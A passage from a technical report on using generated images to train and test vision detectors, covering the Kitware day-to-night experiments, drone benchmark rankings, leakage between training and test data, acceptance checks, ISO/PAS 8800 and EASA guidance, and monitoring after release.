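There is still little official guidance on such records. Kapania and colleagues found that the November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that developers document how they generate synthetic training data and which models they use. The code concerns general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a company that trains only a pedestrian detector, though the company could adopt the practice voluntarily.

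### When imperfect images still help

Flawed images can still be useful, because a detector needs only some of the information in a photograph. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that in several studies, increasing variety helped more than increasing realism. This supports domain randomisation, which can produce images that look quite wrong to a person.

The benefit of generated images depends on what their flaws affect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, images from CUT improved pedestrian detection but worsened traffic light detection, so a team that needs only a pedestrian detector could reasonably use them. Random flaws usually do less harm than systematic ones, because a detector can't learn them as a shortcut.

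How much generated images help also depends on the amount of real data. Nvidia's generated fog clips, for example, helped less as the number of real clips grew. Imperfect images are therefore most useful when real data is scarce, but a team then has the fewest real images to check them against.

Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that more varied training data doesn't guarantee coverage in operation, because nobody can anticipate every variation. They also doubt that the difference between synthetic and real data can ever be fully eliminated. Hashemi and colleagues note that training images don't need to be nearly as faithful as test images. Real images in the same training set can compensate for a flawed generated one, and testing on real images can show whether it did harm, but a flawed test image directly changes the reported result.

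## Testing with generated images and showing that a gap is closed

Developers' test sets usually have the same gaps as their training sets. Outside evaluators have a harder problem because they often receive finished models and a test set but, as Hashemi and colleagues point out, not the training data. They therefore can't check which conditions the models learned from, and if their test set has few night images, they may recommend a model that fails in the dark. Translating some of the daytime test images into night images would fill the gap without new labels or retraining.

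### Errors that change the result

Some flaws in test images make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a translator erases 4% of the pedestrians and leaves their boxes in place. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% then appears to miss

4% + 0.96 × 5% = 8.8%.

Even a perfect detector would appear to miss 4%, so no result on this test set could demonstrate a miss rate below 1%.

Other errors make the detector look too good. Suppose 30% of the pedestrians would be barely visible at night, and the detector would miss 40% of these and 5% of the rest, or 15.5% overall. If the translator leaves everyone clearly visible, the test shows a miss rate of 5%. This kind of error can put an unsafe detector on the road, whereas errors that make detection harder waste a team's time. The two kinds can also cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't prove that the images are sound.

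Generating more images doesn't correct for differences between generated and real pedestrians. At a recall of 80%, 10,000 independent generated pedestrians give a 95% confidence interval of ±0.8 percentage points, compared with ±7.8 for 100 real ones. These intervals cover only sampling error, so if recall is 5 points higher on generated pedestrians than on real ones, the larger test will overstate real recall by about 5 points despite its narrow interval.

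### The Kitware experiments

Hashemi and colleagues tried the idea on two test sets, each with only 100 night images. One had 964 wildlife-camera images for deciding whether an animal was present, and the other had 1,100 street images from BDD100K for detecting objects. For each dataset, they compared a model trained on daytime images with one trained on day and night images. None of the models had trained on generated images.

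A vision-language model first tagged the test images. It recognised night on the wildlife images with 95% precision and recall, almost as well as on BDD100K. It recognised snow on BDD100K, using "winter" as a proxy, with 79% precision and recall, slightly better than rain.

The researchers then estimated which conditions affect a model enough to be worth filling. They used an algorithm to sort the images' embeddings into six clusters and calculated the share of each condition's images that fell into a single cluster. Night scored highest on both datasets, at 79% and 81%, followed by winter on the wildlife images (60%) and rain on BDD100K (50%). However, a condition with few images can easily score high by chance. In a later experiment with too few snow images, rain came first with 71%, based on only 35 images, and winter came third with 49.5%.

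Hashemi and colleagues then translated the daytime test images into night images with CycleGAN-Turbo, fine-tuned on real day and night images from each dataset's training split. The translated images passed if they had lower drift from real night and a smaller neighbour distance than the daytime images, and if adding them filled more of the embedding. On BDD100K, drift fell from 0.51 to 0.12 and FID from 173 to 68, and the images passed. This standard is low because an image only has to resemble night more than a daytime image does.

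The table shows how the models performed. The wildlife scores are F1, and the BDD100K scores are mean average precision.

| Test images | Wildlife, day-only model | Wildlife, day-and-night model | BDD100K, day-only model | BDD100K, day-and-night model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Translated night | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
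| Original test set, mostly day | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Test set with translated night added | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| Test set with real night added | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

On both original test sets, the day-only model ranked first, although it was much worse at night. Adding translated night images to the test sets reversed the ranking, as adding real ones did. An evaluator who used the translated images would therefore have chosen the better model for both tasks.

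The evidence is stronger for the wildlife cameras than for driving. Hashemi and colleagues describe the new margins as significant but report no confidence intervals, and the margin on BDD100K is only 0.014. With two candidates, an uninformative test set would still rank the better one first half the time by chance. The two models differed by 0.039 on the translated street images, only about two-thirds of the 0.057 difference on real night images.

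An evaluator might not have needed the generated images. Both original test sets contained 100 real night images, and scoring these separately would probably have revealed the day-only wildlife model's weakness at night, since its night score was 0.073 against 0.445. The difference on BDD100K is smaller, and 100 images might have been too few to confirm it. The generated images mainly corrected a ranking based on an average in which night images had little weight.

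### When the embedding measures and the detector disagree

Hashemi and colleagues also swapped the two generators. They translated the BDD100K street images with the generator trained on wildlife cameras, whose real night images are mostly grey infrared.

| BDD100K test images | Drift from real night | FID from real night | Day-only model | Day-and-night model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real night | – | – | 0.354 | 0.411 |
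| Translated by the BDD100K generator | 0.12 | 68 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Translated by the wildlife generator | 0.95 | 214 | 0.366 | 0.409 |
| Untranslated day | 0.51 | 173 | 0.526 | 0.517 |

Measured by drift and FID, the wildlife generator's images were further from real night images than untranslated daytime images were. Yet the wildlife generator's images gave almost the same detection scores as the right generator's, and a slightly more accurate score for the day-only model. Drift and FID therefore did not predict which images would give realistic detection scores.

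In the opposite swap, the street generator's images gave the two wildlife models misleading scores of 0.282 and 0.341 instead of 0.073 and 0.445, which hides most of the difference between the models. The acceptance rule only narrowly rejected these images. They passed on drift, with 0.240 against 0.290 for daytime images, but failed on neighbour distance by 0.001.

The researchers suspect that their translator's limited resolution removes fine detail, which a detector needs but a whole-image embedding barely captures. If so, some of the drop from 0.526 to 0.372 could come from image damage rather than darkness. An evaluator can check this by passing daytime images through the same compression without turning them into night. If the score fell from 0.526 to 0.45, damage could account for about half of the original drop.

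The translated rain images often differed from the originals only in a darker sky and overall tone, without the wet roads and umbrellas of real rain. But drift still fell from 0.40 to 0.06 in the embedding of a network trained to recognise weather. Hashemi and colleagues find it encouraging that the network responds to such subtle changes. However, the network may simply associate a dark sky with rain, and they report no detection scores for rain or snow, which could settle the question.

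A team can check whether a measure such as FID works for its own detector. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) compares such measures by reducing each to one value per version of a dataset. The team could similarly make several versions of its generated night images, record how far the detector's score on each version differs from its score on real night images, and keep only the measures that track this difference.

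### Whether the ranking carries over

A generated test set doesn't have to reproduce exact scores to be useful for choosing a model. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) argues that it must at least preserve the order of the models, which Spearman's rank correlation measures:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

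Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with drone images in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* In the first task, they used an image generator to add debris to real aerial views of roads. In the second, they generated scenes of events such as fires and illegal parking, and scored detectors on how well they found the people and vehicles. The debris scores are F1, and the others are average precision multiplied by 100.

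| Task | System | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |
| People and vehicles | Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| People and vehicles | RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| People and vehicles | YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
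| People and vehicles | YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

For debris, the models ranked in the same order on generated and real images (ρ = 1), but only Gemini's lead was statistically clear. When the researchers repeatedly drew 76 of the 200 generated images, to match the size of the real set, Gemini always came first, but the full order matched in only 71% of the draws. For people and vehicles, Faster R-CNN fell from first place to last (ρ = −0.2).

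The generator may not have caused that reversal. The real images came from VisDrone, a general collection of drone photographs, so the two sets showed different kinds of scene. Faster R-CNN also led by only 1.3 points on the real images, and the study gives no confidence intervals for this task. But a separate comparison with real images of the same events found serious gaps in the generated ones. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the generated ones. In three of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or less of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones.

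The size of the error also varied between systems. On generated debris images, F1 fell by about 0.08 for Gemini and 0.21 for Rex-Omni, whose false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image. A team therefore can't measure the error with its old detector and subtract it from the new detector's result. A correct ranking also doesn't show that a detector is safe, because the best of four may still miss more pedestrians than the requirement allows. Zhi and colleagues conclude that generated test sets should complement real ones, not replace them.

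### Leakage from training into testing

The models in the Kitware experiments had trained only on real images. If a team uses the same generator to fill the gap in both its training and its test data, the test result is much less reliable. Suppose the generator leaves a faint halo around every pedestrian. A detector trained on such images may learn to respond to the halo, and find 95% of pedestrians in the generated test but 70% on real roads at night. The generated test would rank it above a detector trained on real night images that finds 80% in both, although the second detector works better on real roads.

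Making the test images with a second generator reduces the problem, unless both generators build on the same pretrained model and inherit its biases. Translators like Contrastive-SDXL, which George and colleagues trained with a detector's loss, are a particularly poor source of test images because that loss trains them to keep pedestrians detectable.

Simple formulas can also cause leakage between development and test data. In the worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, Hawkins uses mathematical models to add fog to the development data and tests the detector in fog on altered images. If the same formula makes the fog in both, a pass may show only that the detector has learned the formula.

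The real images used to train the generator must also stay out of the final test, or the detector may indirectly train on the test streets. The network used to assess the generated images should be independent of the models under test. For the wildlife cameras, however, the embeddings came from the day-and-night model, one of the two candidate models. Hashemi and colleagues suggest combining several networks in future.

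Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even when all its images are real. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 250 pedestrians and reports the best result. If each version has a true recall of 80% and their errors are independent, the reported recall would be about 4.7 percentage points too high. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* warns that correcting or adding to the data after a failed test may invalidate the test set and require the developer to get a new one.

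A team ideally has separate real night drives for training the generator, training the detector, choosing between versions, and the final test. If it has too few for all four, it should set aside the drives for the final test first.

### A sequence of acceptance checks

The checks that need the fewest resources come first, so that a team doesn't use up scarce real test images on a generator that erases pedestrians. The limits in the table are examples, and a team should derive its own from its safety requirements.

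| Check | Example of a pass | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Label audit | At most 3 wrong boxes in a random 800, which puts the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence | Correct the boxes or reject the generator |
| Embedding measures | Generated night images are about as close to real night images as two sets of real night images are to each other | Look for the cause before using the images |
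| Real night test | At most 20 misses among 300 independent pedestrians, which puts the miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence | Treat the gap as open |
| Real day test | No measured loss on 5,000 pedestrians | Change the mix of training images |
| Monitoring in operation | The miss rate at night stays within the limit | Restrict night operation and investigate |

Zhi and colleagues show how to audit labels thoroughly. For their debris set, an automatic screen rejected blurred or implausible images, and a person reviewed the rest one by one. An annotator then drew new boxes on the generated image instead of reusing old ones, and a second person checked them. For night images, annotators need the daytime original beside them, because they would otherwise miss pedestrians hidden by the dark. A team should also record how many pedestrians were invisible in the night version, so that it can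 report them separately.

The embedding limit is stricter than the rule in the Kitware experiments. Comparing two sets of real night images shows how much distance ordinary variation produces. These measures failed to predict detection scores on BDD100K, so the next check is still needed when the value is good, and a bad value is a reason to investigate.

Only the real night test can show that the gap is closed. Its images must come from drives that were not used to train the detector or the generator. The team should freeze the detector and set its confidence threshold and the pass mark before the test. Zhi and colleagues likewise fixed every model's settings before comparing results. The team should also test the old detector on the same images, because both detectors might pass if the drives are easy.

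The daytime test needs enough pedestrians to rule out a meaningful loss in recall. Suppose the test has 5,000 pedestrians, and the old and new detectors each find 2% of them that the other misses, so their recall is equal. The team can then be 95% confident that the true daytime loss is below about 0.5 percentage points.

DNV's *Six steps to achieving trustworthy synthetic data in healthcare* describes a similar sequence for medicine. A team defines the intended use, assesses the generator's training data and output, compares the result with real-world benchmarks, carries out analytical and clinical validation, and documents the outcome in a "synthetic data card". Defining the intended use first is useful for vision too, because a team can then set stricter limits for test images than for training images.

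### What official texts accept

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as image generators and automatic taggers, so developers have to justify using these tools by other means.

The worked example by Hawkins uses generated data for both development and verification. When the development data has too few images of heavy rain, the team adds synthetic ones, and people check random samples of the images from generative AI for relevance and accuracy. The verification set, which includes difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, contains altered images only where the team can't obtain real ones. Hawkins sets no maximum share for generated images, but the example requires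 all images, including generated ones, to represent what the vehicle's camera would record.

EASA takes a similar position in its guidance, which is a concept paper and not a regulation. Where data is incomplete or unrepresentative, developers may complement it with synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors. This passage covers the data from which they draw the training, validation and test sets, so it does not confine synthetic data to training. Developers should pay particular attention to the independence of the test set, and they should test the trained model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. If they generate images of those conditions, they still have to show that the images meet the data quality requirements.

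There is still little general guidance. ISO's *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems*, a draft technical report in its approval phase, is intended to outline concepts, methods and uses. In a 2026 white paper, the defence company Thales argues that assuring a model built with synthetic data requires assuring the data first. It also warns that checks that work for one dataset may not work for another. The results from the swapped generators support that warning, because the embedding measures were useful for the wildlife cameras but misleading for the streets.

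### From test records to a safety argument

A safety argument links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Hawkins builds one from the chain of stop-sign requirements described earlier and the verification results. Abbaspour and colleagues connect each safety requirement to measurable properties of the dataset and to evidence that the dataset has them. Generated images can support some parts of such an argument better than others.

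| Claim | Evidence from real images | Evidence from generated images |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contains the required conditions | Number of images and drives per condition | A separate count, with the label audit and the generator's version |
| The detector meets the requirement at night | Miss rate and interval on the reserved drives | None |
| Performance doesn't collapse in rare combinations | Whatever recordings exist | The level of fog or darkness at which the score falls below the requirement |
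| The developer knows and controls the remaining weaknesses | Failures in tests and in operation | Failures in generated scenes, once real images confirm them |

The third row describes a good use of a generator, because a developer can increase the fog in the same scene step by step. The result is relative, so if the detector's score drops at a simulated haze of 0.5, someone still has to work out what visibility that corresponds to on a real road.

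Some conditions may have no real test images. A failure on generated images is then worth investigating, but a pass is weak evidence because the images may be too easy. Developers should state this limitation in the argument, and the surrounding system may have to compensate for it. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the operating domain in which the AI component does not meet its requirements. Hawkins gives the example of renegotiating the requirements so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

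### Monitoring after release

A test on drives reserved for testing covers a few hundred pedestrians, whereas a fleet encounters that many in hours. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, lists reliability measures for operation as well as for data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a loop in which developers flag errors from operation, send the images for relabelling, retrain the model and release it again. At Waymo, a separate "critic" model flags poor driving automatically.

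Suppose a developer claims that the system misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians at night, counting a miss only if the system never detects the person. If the fleet meets 20,000 such pedestrians a month, the developer should expect up to 20 misses. An alarm set to go off at 31 misses in a month would do so by chance in about 1% of months. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would have about a 94% chance of going off within a month.

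This works only if the developer learns of every miss. If the fleet's triggers catch one miss in five, the expected number falls to 4. An alarm set at 9 would have a similar rate of false alarms, about 2%, but would detect a doubled miss rate in only 41% of months. If the developer doesn't know what share of misses the triggers catch, a low count could mean a good detector or poor triggers. People therefore also need to label a random sample of night recordings in full, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

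The sample also shows whether conditions have changed. A car approved on the assumption that it encounters 20% of its pedestrians at night may encounter 35% at night after a taxi company buys it for evening work. New headlights or a new camera can also make the old test images unrepresentative. EASA expects developers to repeat the evaluation on the version of the model they will install, because converting the model for the vehicle's hardware can change its behaviour.

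The developer should split the incoming night drives at random before anyone looks at them, and keep one part out of training to test the next version.
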